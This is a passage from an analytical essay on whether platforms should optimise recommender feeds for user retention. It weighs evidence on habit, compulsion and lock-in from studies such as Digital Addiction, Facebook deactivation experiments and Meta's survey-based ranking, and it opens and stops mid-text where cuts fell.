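The case for trusting the student's view in the morning is that by then they know how the whole evening affected them, whereas at midnight they were only comparing one more video with going to bed. But considered wishes can also mislead, as with the unwatched DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*. A feed built on such wishes might fill up with worthy documentaries when someone tired after work would get more from a comedy. This objection applies more to asking people what they would like to watch than to asking whether they regret what they watched,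 because they can answer the second question from experience.

Moehring and colleagues also prefer deliberate signals, but they trust retention more. They call a signal clear if it has one plausible meaning and ambiguous if it has several. They count purchases as ambiguous because some are impulse buys, and follows because people sometimes follow accounts they dislike. Yet they list long-term retention as clear, alongside survey answers. By the standard they apply to purchases, retention should also be ambiguous, since some people return on impulse or because they can't easily leave.

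Asking people about regret can reveal compulsion, if they answer accurately. It can also separate good habits from bad ones, although people may not remember visits they made without thinking. Whether a survey detects lock-in depends on its wording. The student who stays on the party-photo app to avoid missing invitations would be sorry to lose her account but glad if the app closed for everyone. If the only question is whether she would miss the app, she will be counted as a satisfied user.

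### Correcting the inputs

The best case for keeping retention depends on measuring it over a long period. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that there is a pretty good argument that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. If he is right about most users, a company might do better to keep retention and correct for its errors than to replace it with a survey that few people answer.

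One correction is to stop treating unwanted engagement as a sign of interest. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about tolerance, their term for carrying on with a recommendation after realising you don't want it. People described wasted time and frustration. In records from shopping and short-video services, users with more of this behaviour, such as clicking without buying, became less active.

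The researchers then relabelled such behaviour in the training data of a video platform with millions of users, so that its model no longer treated disappointed clicks as successes. In A/B tests, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. This deals with some clickbait, but the researchers still judged the change by whether people came back the next day. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

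### Reading usefulness from the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate useful returns from impulsive ones. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they model users as having an impulsive system and a forward-looking one, but they let impulse affect whether people come back as well as how long they stay. They assume that a moreish session may bring someone back soon but its effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts.

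The paper describes a person's visits as a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁(t′)β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂(t′)β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))], summed over all earlier visits t′

- λ(t) is the rate at which the person visits at time t, for example in visits per day.
- μ is the base rate, which doesn't depend on earlier visits.
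- α₁(t′) is the number of extra visits that the session at time t′ is expected to trigger through impulse, and α₂(t′) is the number it is expected to trigger through usefulness.
- β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which those two effects fade. The model assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂.

The values of α depend on what the person saw. The model describes each item by a list of features, v, and each person by two lists of the same length. One, u₁, represents what the person finds moreish, and the other, u₂, what they find useful:

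α₁ = φ(v̄·u₁) and α₂ = φ(v̄·u₂)

Here v̄ is the average of the features of the items in the session. The function φ keeps each α between 0 and 0.5, so that visits don't trigger further visits without limit. Once the company has estimated u₂, it ranks items by v·u₂ and ignores u₁.

This example shows how timing can help. It uses the decay rates from the paper's simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, with time measured in days. Suppose a gossip session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a Spanish lesson has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. The table shows the extra visits that each directly triggers.

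| Session | First 6 hours | Next 18 hours | After the first day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.275 | 0.181 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| Spanish lesson | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.149 | 0.5 |

A company that counted visits over the following month would give the two sessions equal credit. But the lesson triggers more than three times as many visits after the first day, so the model rates it as more useful. Agarwal and colleagues warn against simply maximising daily active users, because in their model a company could do that by making every session so moreish that people keep coming back on impulse.

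The estimation picks the values that make the recorded visits most probable. The paper proves that, with enough data, it will find the true values under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different rates, the sessions must vary enough to reveal the person's response to every feature, and what the app shows must not depend on when the person visited before. Real feeds can easily break the last condition. Pinterest, for example, treats regular and less regular users differently when it ranks pictures.

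The experiments used only simulated users. Ranking by the estimated u₂ achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by u₁ + u₂, which stood in for engagement, achieved about half as much even when the two lists conflicted only slightly. The estimates of u₁ and u₂ were very poor when both effects faded at the same rate, and improved as the difference between the rates grew.

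The experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated person. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data, although the paper suggests pooling the records of similar users. The simulated users also followed the model exactly, so the experiments test the estimation method but not the assumption that useful effects last longer than impulsive ones.

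### Why lasting effects need not be useful

The method can identify one effect that fades quickly and another that fades slowly. The label "utility" for the slow effect comes from the assumption about β₁ and β₂, and more data on visits can't show whether the label is correct.

Some kinds of habit and lock-in do no harm here. Someone who checks the weather whenever they put the kettle on, or a parent who needs messages from their child's class, would open the app whatever it had shown them the day before. Their visits mostly go into the base rate μ, which doesn't affect the ranking, so this is an improvement on raw retention.

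The problem is content that creates a habit or lock-in. If every visit adds one unit to Becker and Murphy's stock of past use, which fades at a rate δ, the stock at time t is:

S(t) = Σ e^(−δ(t−t′)), summed over all earlier visits t′

Suppose a person's rate of visits rises in proportion to this stock, so it equals μ + kS(t). This matches the slow part of the Hawkes formula when β₂ = δ and α₂ = k/δ. A slowly fading addiction and a lasting benefit therefore produce the same pattern of visits. If gossip adds more to the stock than Spanish does, the method will rate gossip as more useful.

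Lock-in can have the same effect. Someone who accepts a suggestion to upload ten years of photographs will probably keep returning for months, however poor the service is. Adding a third term for habit or lock-in to the formula wouldn't solve the problem, because the timing of visits wouldn't distinguish one slow effect from another.

The method also undervalues help that people need only once. Someone who learns to bleed a radiator may have no reason to return until next winter. If compulsive use lasts and useful visits don't bring people back, ranking by the slow effect could be worse than ranking by total retention.

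Agarwal and colleagues don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and they accept that people may keep returning to a product that fails to meet their long-term goals. They still expect the method to be a better guide than engagement on the whole, citing evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated. That expectation is reasonable if most of the harm comes from brief impulses, but the method doesn't help with people whose use is compulsive and persistent.

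### Guardrails and constraints

A company can also keep retention as its target but limit what it may sacrifice to raise it. The simplest way is a guardrail metric. For example, the company might reject a change that raises retention if users also report more regret.

A more elaborate way is to build the limits into the ranking system. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a YouTube system that tries to solve this problem:

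maximise J₁(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≥ bₖ for k = 2, …, m

Here π is the way the system ranks videos. J₁ is the total of the main reward that it expects over time, with later rewards counting for less. The other J's are the same totals for secondary objectives, and each bₖ is a floor that the system should not go below. YouTube scores each video by:

score = [P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × (L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₘLₘ)

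P(click) is the probability that someone who looks at the video in the list will click on it, and P(leave) is the probability that they will leave the list at that point. Lₖ is the lift, or how much more future reward k the system predicts if they click than if they leave. Someone who leaves the list may still find a video through search, so a click should get credit only for the difference.

Engineers used to have to search for new weights on the secondary objectives whenever they changed the system. YouTube now recalculates the weights during training. It occasionally moves a random video to the top of the list and measures how well the weighted lift correlates with each secondary reward. It then picks the weights that change the main objective least while keeping each correlation above a minimum. This guarantees a correlation in recent data, which is weaker than guaranteeing the long-term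 outcome.

The main reward in this YouTube system measures people's satisfaction with the videos they watch. In an A/B test, the first version raised a long-term satisfaction metric by 0.21% compared with the old formula. Adding the model of clicking and leaving raised it by a further 0.66%.

Another company could use the same method with retention as the main reward and a survey answer as the constraint. How much this helps depends on how strict the constraint is. In the example with saved items and late-night scrolling, the best change for retention raised it by 0.36 and raised benefit by only 0.14. A constraint that only forbids a fall in benefit would not alter that choice. But if the company required benefit to rise by at least 0.5, it would raise saved items by 0.8 and scrolling by 0.6. Retention would then rise by 0.34, only 0.02 less than before, and benefit would rise more than three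 times as much.

When scrolling had a stronger effect on retention (0.5), the best change for retention lowered benefit by 0.09. In this case, a guardrail against any fall in benefit would prevent the harm with almost no loss of retention, but it would leave users no better off than before.

Guardrails can address compulsion if the company measures regret, and lock-in if it measures how hard it is to leave, for example by timing how long people take to export their photos. They do nothing about harms that the company doesn't measure, and they can miss small harms that it does. Suppose ratings out of five have a standard deviation of 1, and a test collects 10,000 ratings in each group. If a change lowers the average rating by 0.01, the test will fail to detect it about nine times out of ten. If the company launches 20 such changes without detecting the harm, the average rating falls by 0.2.

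### Taking temptation into account

Anwar and colleagues combine behaviour with ratings to estimate how enriching and how tempting each item is. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more reflection. If λ_F is the weight on enrichment in a rating and λ_C is the weight on it in a choice, then:

rating score − choice score = (λ_F − λ_C) × (enrichment − temptation)

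An item that people choose eagerly but rate poorly therefore has more temptation than enrichment.

Their recommender suggests the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, counting the enrichment from whatever the user does if they turn it down. In an invented example, λ_C is 0.4. On some evenings the user's alternative is scrolling through another app, which has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 7. On others it is sleep, with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3. Both alternatives have a choice score of 5.0, so the user accepts a recommendation only if it scores at least 5.0.

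| Recommendation (enrichment, temptation) | Choice score | Enrichment if the alternative is scrolling | Enrichment if the alternative is sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary (9, 1) | 4.2 | 2, because the user scrolls | 8, because the user sleeps |
| Cookery show (6, 5) | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Game show (3, 9) | 6.6 | 3 | 3 |

The cookery show is the best suggestion when the user would otherwise scroll. When the user would otherwise sleep, it is better to suggest the documentary, which they will ignore, or nothing at all. If the platform can't tell the two cases apart and they are equally common, the cookery show is best on average. Scrolling and sleeping have the same choice score, so the platform couldn't tell from the suggestions people accept which one they are giving up. The paper's method therefore also requires feedback about what people do off the platform.

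In simulations and in tests on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the approach did better than taking choices at face value or recommending by enrichment alone. It addresses poor self-control directly, and would sometimes require a platform to give up a visit. But it assumes that people compare their options before choosing, and they don't when they open an app automatically. It also takes their alternatives as given, so it doesn't help someone whose alternatives are poor because the company has made leaving difficult. Anwar and colleagues think it suits YouTube or Netflix better than social networks, where people see a post almost as soon as the feed recommends it.

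### Suggested breaks

Many platforms let users set up reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose that the platform should learn when to suggest one. They use equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Foxes that eat too many rabbits go hungry later, and in the same way, a person who uses an app too much loses interest in it:

dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

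dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

These letters have new meanings. λ is the rate at which a person turns to the app, and z is their interest in it, from 0 to 1. The app suggests a break on a share p of those occasions and recommends something on the rest. Use declines at rate α unless good recommendations sustain it, and β is the strength of their effect. Interest recovers at a rate that depends on γ, and δ determines how quickly use reduces it.

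Setting both rates of change to zero gives the long-run rate of use:

λ* = (γ/δ) × [1/(1 − p) − (α/β)/(1 − p)²]

Breaks can increase this rate only if β is more than twice α, and the share of breaks that maximizes it is then 1 − 2α/β. Suppose β is five times α. Without breaks, λ* is 0.8 × γ/δ. If the app suggests a break 60% of the time, λ* rises to 1.25 × γ/δ. The person then turns to the app 56% more often but sees about 38% fewer recommendations, because most visits now end in a suggested break.

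In simulations based on two real datasets, the learned schedule kept people more engaged than simpler rules did, and often came close to the best possible result. However, it was optimized only for engagement. Someone who wants to scroll less might be glad to see fewer items, but the schedule is designed to bring them back more often. The equations contain no measure of benefit, so a gossip app and a Spanish-learning app that were equally engaging would get the same number of breaks. The breaks address fatigue from overuse, but not habit or lock-in. If a person uses the app compulsively, a break that restores their interest may restore the compulsion too.

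A break that users set for themselves is more informative, because it is the kind of deliberate choice the Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the best evidence. A company could count a visit towards retention only if it falls within the limits the person has set. If the student set a limit of eleven o'clock, opening the app again at midnight would no longer count as a success. This would correct retention only for the minority who use such settings.

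## How much returning is habit, compulsion or lock-in

Whether a company needs any of these corrections depends on how often people come back without benefiting. If they do so on one visit in fifty, retention is a tolerable target, and a survey that few people answer could easily introduce larger errors than it removes. At one visit in three, however, a company that fits its weights to retention will often promote the wrong things.

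Even the closest studies only indirectly measure how much returning is due to habit, compulsion or lock-in. Economists have recorded how much people cut back their use when they get help, how they feel after weeks away from a platform, and what they would pay to leave it. Most of this evidence is about social networks in the United States.

### Paying people to scroll less

The most detailed evidence on self-control comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021). The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study between March and July 2020. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, people averaged 153 minutes a day across all six. The paper calls all of this social media use, although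 people spent more time in web browsers than on any of the other five except Facebook.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who got no such offer. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

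To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Participants who reached a limit could usually get more time that day, but in most versions of the tool they had to wait between two and twenty minutes for it. Without being paid to, 89% set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

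On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Like the smokers who tore up dollar bills, they were willing to pay for help restraining themselves.

The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, which also let them test whether people plan around their habits. A rational addict would have started cutting down at once, as a rational smoker would before a tax increase. Participants cut down in advance by only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for a rational addict. Yet when asked, they correctly predicted that the payments would go on affecting their use after the money stopped, so they knew about the habit but mostly didn't plan around it.

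### How the 31% estimate works

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is about twice the effect they measured when people set limits, because habit should make the effect of better self-control build up over time.

The payments show how quickly. A cut of 56 minutes a day was followed by a reduction of 19 minutes in the next three weeks, so each minute cut removed about 0.34 minutes from the next period. The reduction of 12 minutes in the period after that has two parts. About 6.5 minutes came from the reduction of 19 just before it (19 × 0.34). The remaining 5.5 must have come directly from the original cut, at about 0.10 minutes for each minute. The direct effect of past use therefore shrinks by about 70% every three weeks, and its total is:

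0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + … ≈ 0.49

In other words, every minute of daily use that someone keeps up supports another 0.49 minutes through habit. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If people kept that up for good, the weaker habit would remove another 0.49 × 24.3 minutes, which would weaken the habit further, and so on:

long-run reduction = 24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

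Dividing 48 by the starting average of 153 gives 31%.

The doubling is the weak step, because if habit worked this way, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the tension and suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 31% therefore depends on the model being right as well as on the randomised comparison that supports the 16%.

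Other choices probably make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although many people extended theirs. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger figures, and the estimate also rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble American adults in age, education and other characteristics. On the other hand, the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and a tool that was hard to find in a settings menu would have had less effect.

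The experiment is also from the first months of the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same data, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short-video feeds have since become much more common. They don't know what the estimate would be for today's apps.

For a company that targets retention, though, the main difficulty is that the 31% measures minutes rather than visits. Someone who cuts down from 150 minutes a day to 100 may still open every app every day. Poor self-control could therefore account for about a third of the time people spend but a much smaller share of the days on which they return. It could also account for a larger share of those days if people mostly regret opening the app at all.

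### Habits that people are content with

The authors acknowledge in both papers that some of the habit the experiment measured may be welcome. Someone who spends a month finding good woodworking channels, for example, has more reason to watch videos the month after. In the model, people without self-control problems would use the six apps for about 105 minutes a day, or about 54 if they also formed no habits. So, as a rough estimate, habit would account for around 50 minutes a day of use that people would have chosen in advance.

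The 31% refers to addiction in the economists' sense, which covers any combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Someone who regularly scrolls for twenty minutes longer than she meant to would fit this definition, though a doctor would not treat her for it. The medical sense is narrower, and the DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

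Participants' answers before the experiment suggest that severe problems are much less common than mild ones. The researchers asked about 16 kinds of behaviour. Nine of them, such as feeling anxious without the phone or trying to cut down and failing, are signs of more serious addiction. On average, 11% of people reported each of these nine "often" or "always". A larger share, 41%, reported at least one of the nine, but it is fairly easy to qualify with nine chances. The most common of the 16 was checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70% of people did often or always, though many of them were presumably turning off an alarm.

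About 42% of participants said they used their phone the right amount, and most thought it made their life better. Another 19% thought it made their life worse. Anderson and Wood's title, *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*, fits the first group well. People who have picked up the language of addiction may also describe an ordinary habit in alarming terms, which would inflate survey estimates of addiction. The limits are harder to explain this way, because people kept them for weeks and gave up money for them.

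People also differ widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that fits its weights to total time instead of days of use gives that 13% a great deal of influence over the weights.

Even for people who overuse an app, the loss may be modest, and they can still be far better off with the app than without it. Paying people $2.50 for each hour they gave up cut use by 56 minutes a day, so by simple proportion it would take about $1.09 an hour to cut the 24.3 minutes that limits removed. The loss on those minutes ranges from almost nothing to $1.09 an hour and averages about 55 cents an hour, which comes to $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. The brief scales this up to $20.3 billion a year for all American users and compares it with estimates that a single platform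 gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

Estimates of total value like these usually start from how much people would have to be paid to give up the product. The next two groups of experiments raise doubts about that starting point.

### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow found that keeping people away from Facebook made them better off, the opposite of what we would expect if returning to it benefited them. They recruited 2,897 people through advertisements and paid some of them to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those who left used Facebook for about an hour a day less, and their score on an index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

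*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with independent academics who had the final say over the analysis and the text. The samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They offered the others $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone would experience deactivating.

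Afterwards, people reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The table compares those who stayed away for all six weeks with those who came back after one week.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Daily minutes saved on the platform's phone app | 37 | 20 |
| Change in daily minutes on all phone apps | −9 | about 0 |

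The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant on its own, but not after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers had committed to in advance. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the median to just above the 52nd percentile. The Facebook and Instagram effects are about 22% and 15% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy. In the 2020 experiment with limits and payments, the paid group's wellbeing also rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people found it easier to concentrate.

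An average effect close to zero can hide the fact that some people gained and others lost. Instagram's effect was largest for women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations without it. Facebook's effect was larger for people over 35. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so these findings are less certain than the main results.

The last two rows of the table show that people who gave up Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before, and people who gave up Facebook put about three-quarters of the time they saved into other apps. The study therefore compares one platform with the other apps on the phone, and provides little evidence about life without any of them. This is a reasonable comparison for a company interpreting its own retention, because users who left would probably go to those other apps.

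The main weakness is the sample. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people, and fewer than one in 200 of them ended up in the study. Everyone in the sample had agreed to leave for $25 a week, so the results exclude anyone who would have needed more, perhaps because the platform was their only contact with distant relatives. Participants also knew they were in an experiment about deactivation, and the effects of five extra weeks away before an election may differ from those of a year away.

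Still, the results are evidence against inferring benefit from a high rate of return. These people felt slightly better on average without the platform, though about 90% of them had used it on any given day before the experiment.

They also wanted money to leave, which by revealed preference means that they would lose something by leaving. One way to reconcile the two findings is that people value things that three questions about mood don't measure. A woman might want to know what her cousins are doing even if the news makes her no happier. Or people may misjudge how they will feel without the platform, as the high-school smokers misjudged their future smoking. A defender of retention would choose the first explanation and a critic the second, but the deactivation experiments can't show which is right. A third explanation is that people ask to be paid to leave because everyone else is staying.

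### The price of leaving alone

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for lock-in by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the experiment in more detail.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. Each named the lowest payment she would accept, and the researchers then drew an offer at random. She could take the offer only if it was at least that amount. A student who would accept $50 but asked for $80 would not raise the offer, and she would miss out if it fell between the two.

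The researchers varied what would happen to everyone else. These are the average answers of students who used each platform:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers ask other participants on campus to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

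The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth, and by that measure about 90% of users put a positive value on the platforms. In the last row the average value is negative, meaning the average user would pay to make the platform disappear from campus, including from her own phone. In this case, 60% of users put a negative value on TikTok and 46% on Instagram.

The average TikTok user is therefore in the same position as the student with the party-photo app. Writing out what each price compares shows how much being left out costs:

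(using it while others do) − (not using it while others do) = $55

(using it while others do) − (nobody using it) = −$24

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

(nobody using it) − (not using it while others do) = $79

Being without TikTok costs the average user $79 more when her friends are on it than when they aren't. For Instagram the difference is $53. Her decision to return depends only on the cost of being without the app while everyone else stays. The cost when everyone else is off it too shows whether she is better off because the app exists, so a company can't infer from her return that she benefits.

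Students' own explanations fit this. Among users who wished the platform would go away, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Non-users were even keener to be rid of the platforms, and 83% of them would have paid something for a campus without TikTok. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% wanted to live in a world without it.

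The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. College students live among their friends and may feel left out more than most people, and going four weeks without an app on one campus is different from living in a world where it never existed. A student might also be willing to pay because she thinks TikTok is bad for her classmates, even if it isn't bad for her. The results also varied with the method. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% who put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% against 46%.

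The result matters for retention even if the true numbers are much smaller, because an ordinary A/B test cannot detect this problem. When a company tests a new feed on some of its users, nearly all of their friends stay on the platform, so the test only measures how people behave while their friends are still there.

The students' answers also affect how to read the deactivation experiments. Participants in those studies left while their friends stayed, so their emotional state should already include any distress at missing out. Their emotional state still improved slightly, and it might have improved more if everyone had left together.

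### Pinterest's badge

None of these studies shows how easily a company can change how often people return, but an experiment at Pinterest gives some idea. According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2015 account, Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting. Daily active users rose by 7% soon after the experiment began. The test ran for more than a year, during which the effect shrank to 2.5%.

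Part of the initial rise was probably curiosity, since people open an app to see what the badge means and many then learn that it wasn't worth opening. Nearly two-thirds of the effect disappeared, but the rest lasted more than a year, which is much longer than almost any test runs. This suggests that the badge was sometimes worth responding to, or that people don't always stop responding to things that disappoint them.

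The coloured dot's 2.5% gain is also very large compared with gains from ranking changes. Pinterest's new ranking term for further saves and downloads raised weekly active users by only about 0.1%. The two figures are a decade apart and use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the dot seems to have done far more for retention than the improvement to the recommendations.

This doesn't show that the badge was bad for anyone. It may have reminded people of a kitchen they were planning or told them that a friend had sent them a picture, or it may equally have trained them to clear a dot. Sigerson and colleagues report only the effect on daily use, which would be the same in either case. Facebook's notification experiment suggests that fewer interruptions can also bring people back, so we can't assume that every cue works against the user, or even that every cue raises use in the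 end.

### The visits that new weights add

Suppose people open an app 1,000 times a day and 100 of those visits are unwanted. The company adopts new weights that add ten visits a day, eight of them unwanted. The unwanted share of all visits rises only from 10% to 10.7%, so retention is still a good measure of benefit across all visits. But the company chose the new weights because of the ten extra visits, and 80% of those benefited nobody.

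Conversely, even if 60% of visits to an app are unwanted, better recommendations might add ten visits that people are glad of. The average share of unwanted visits, measured across all visits, shows whether people would be better off without the app. Fitting weights to retention helps or harms depending on the marginal share, which covers only the visits that a change adds.

The evidence so far is mostly about the average visit, since deactivation removes good and bad visits together and collective traps concern the value of a whole platform. A parent who needs messages from her child's class will open the app under both the old weights and the new ones, so her visits cancel out when the company compares the two. Lock-in could therefore explain a large share of all returning and still have little effect on which weights score higher on retention. It would affect the comparison if the new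 weights made people miss more by staying away, for example by promoting posts in which friends arrange to meet.

The payments in *Digital Addiction* come closer to measuring what an extra minute of use is worth. People gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued those minutes highly. If new weights mostly add minutes of that kind, the company is competing for time that its users value little. But the minutes people give up when paid may not be the same kind that a change in ranking adds. Pinterest's badge does isolate the extra visits, but nobody reports whether people benefited from them.

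An app also has no single marginal share, because the share depends on what the company changes. Even one feature can help or harm users. Kleinberg and colleagues expect the effect of autoplay to depend on what it plays. Finding that past changes were good for users is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will be.

Courts now face a version of this problem. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues write that a key challenge is to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones, because both increase the time people spend. Their test is whether people would want the feature if they had to choose in advance. Someone choosing on Sunday for the week ahead might ask for better recommendations but decline autoplay after midnight. They call for more research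 on the distinction.

A company could measure the marginal share by recording benefit in the same A/B tests that it uses to measure retention. ShareChat's tests of new weights, which had millions of users, would have been well suited to this. But each change affects so few visits that its effect on average benefit is hard to detect. Suppose new weights bring back one extra person in a thousand on a given day, and the visit lowers that person's mood by half a standard deviation, which is a large effect. The group's average mood then falls by 0.0005 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need about 63 million answers in each group. The deactivation study needed fewer than 20,000 people to detect the effect of Facebook because it had people stop using Facebook entirely.

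Testing a larger change would help. If the company changed the weights enough to bring back ten extra people in a thousand, and the harm to each stayed the same, about 630,000 answers per group would be enough. But a larger change may bring back different people for different reasons, so the company would still have to guess whether the result applied to the smaller change it meant to launch.

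## Whether surveys can do the work of a long-term target

A company that wants to fit its weights to survey answers has to choose which question to ask. One way is to see which question's answers best predict whether people come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with three questions about recommended videos.

### Three questions and the next day's return

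Meta ran the three surveys separately in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question. One asked whether a video had been worth the person's time, another how well it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question appeared right after a randomly chosen video, which the person might have watched or skipped.

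The researchers then built a model to predict whether each person would watch videos on the platform again the next day. Its inputs already included four weeks of past activity, what the person had done that day and how they had responded to the video. The researchers added the answers to one question at a time and checked whether the predictions improved.

They measured this by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen person who returned the next day as more likely to return than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

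| Information in the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Behaviour and likelihood of returning | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Behaviour and "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Behaviour and match with interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. With answers to that question, the model put 86% of pairs in the right order instead of 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth the person's time did not improve the ordering.

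Meta went on to use the question about returning in its ranking. As Bakhshi and colleagues explain, a second model predicts the probability p that a person would say they were likely to return for more posts like a given video. The video's ranking score then changes by:

- +α if p is above 0.76
- −β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38
- 0 if p is anywhere in between

The numbers α and β set the strength of the adjustment. A video with p = 0.08 loses three times as much as one with p = 0.28.

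In a 14-day A/B test, this raised sessions per user by an estimated 0.030% (95% interval 0.004% to 0.056%), or about one extra session per 3,300. Negative feedback fell by much more. People pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often, and the prevalence of content that users reported fell by 1.4%.

### Choosing a question because it predicts retention

The drop in negative feedback suggests that people saw fewer videos they disliked, which is an improvement. But the question about returning asks people to predict their own behaviour, and they can correctly predict that they will return even when returning isn't good for them. The student who scrolls until one in the morning could honestly answer "very likely" every night, and so could someone who dislikes the platform but has all their friends on it.

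A survey question chosen because it predicts retention has the same faults as retention. Habit, poor self-control and lock-in all bring people back, so they make "very likely" a more accurate answer. Of Meta's three questions, "worth your time" is the closest to a question about benefit, but a company that selected questions by AUC would drop it. ShareChat's rule against metrics that contradict its north star would have a similar effect.

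According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have also tried different wordings to find a survey question whose answers match their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may be useful in ranking, but its agreement with the older measure is not independent evidence that the older measure is right.

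There is a more innocent explanation for the failure of "worth your time". One video seldom decides whether anyone returns. Suppose someone watches 100 videos in a day, and their average value completely determines whether she comes back tomorrow. If the values of the videos are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any one of them and the day's average is:

1/√100 = 0.1

One honest survey answer would then explain only 1% of the variation in what determines whether she returns. Adding it to a model that already includes data from her last four weeks would barely change the predictions, even though her return in this example depends only on whether the product is worth her time.

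The question about returning has an advantage here because the answer partly reflects the person's existing habits. Someone who opens the app every day will probably say she is likely to return after almost any video. This would also explain why the question helped most with users whose habits Meta knew least about.

Meta's comparison therefore doesn't show that "worth your time" would be a bad target. A fairer test would add up many answers, or rank videos by the predicted answer and see what happened. The published A/B test covered only the question about returning. Although the paper has "long-term user value" in its subtitle, Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day return and a two-week experiment don't establish that value.

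### How many answers a test needs

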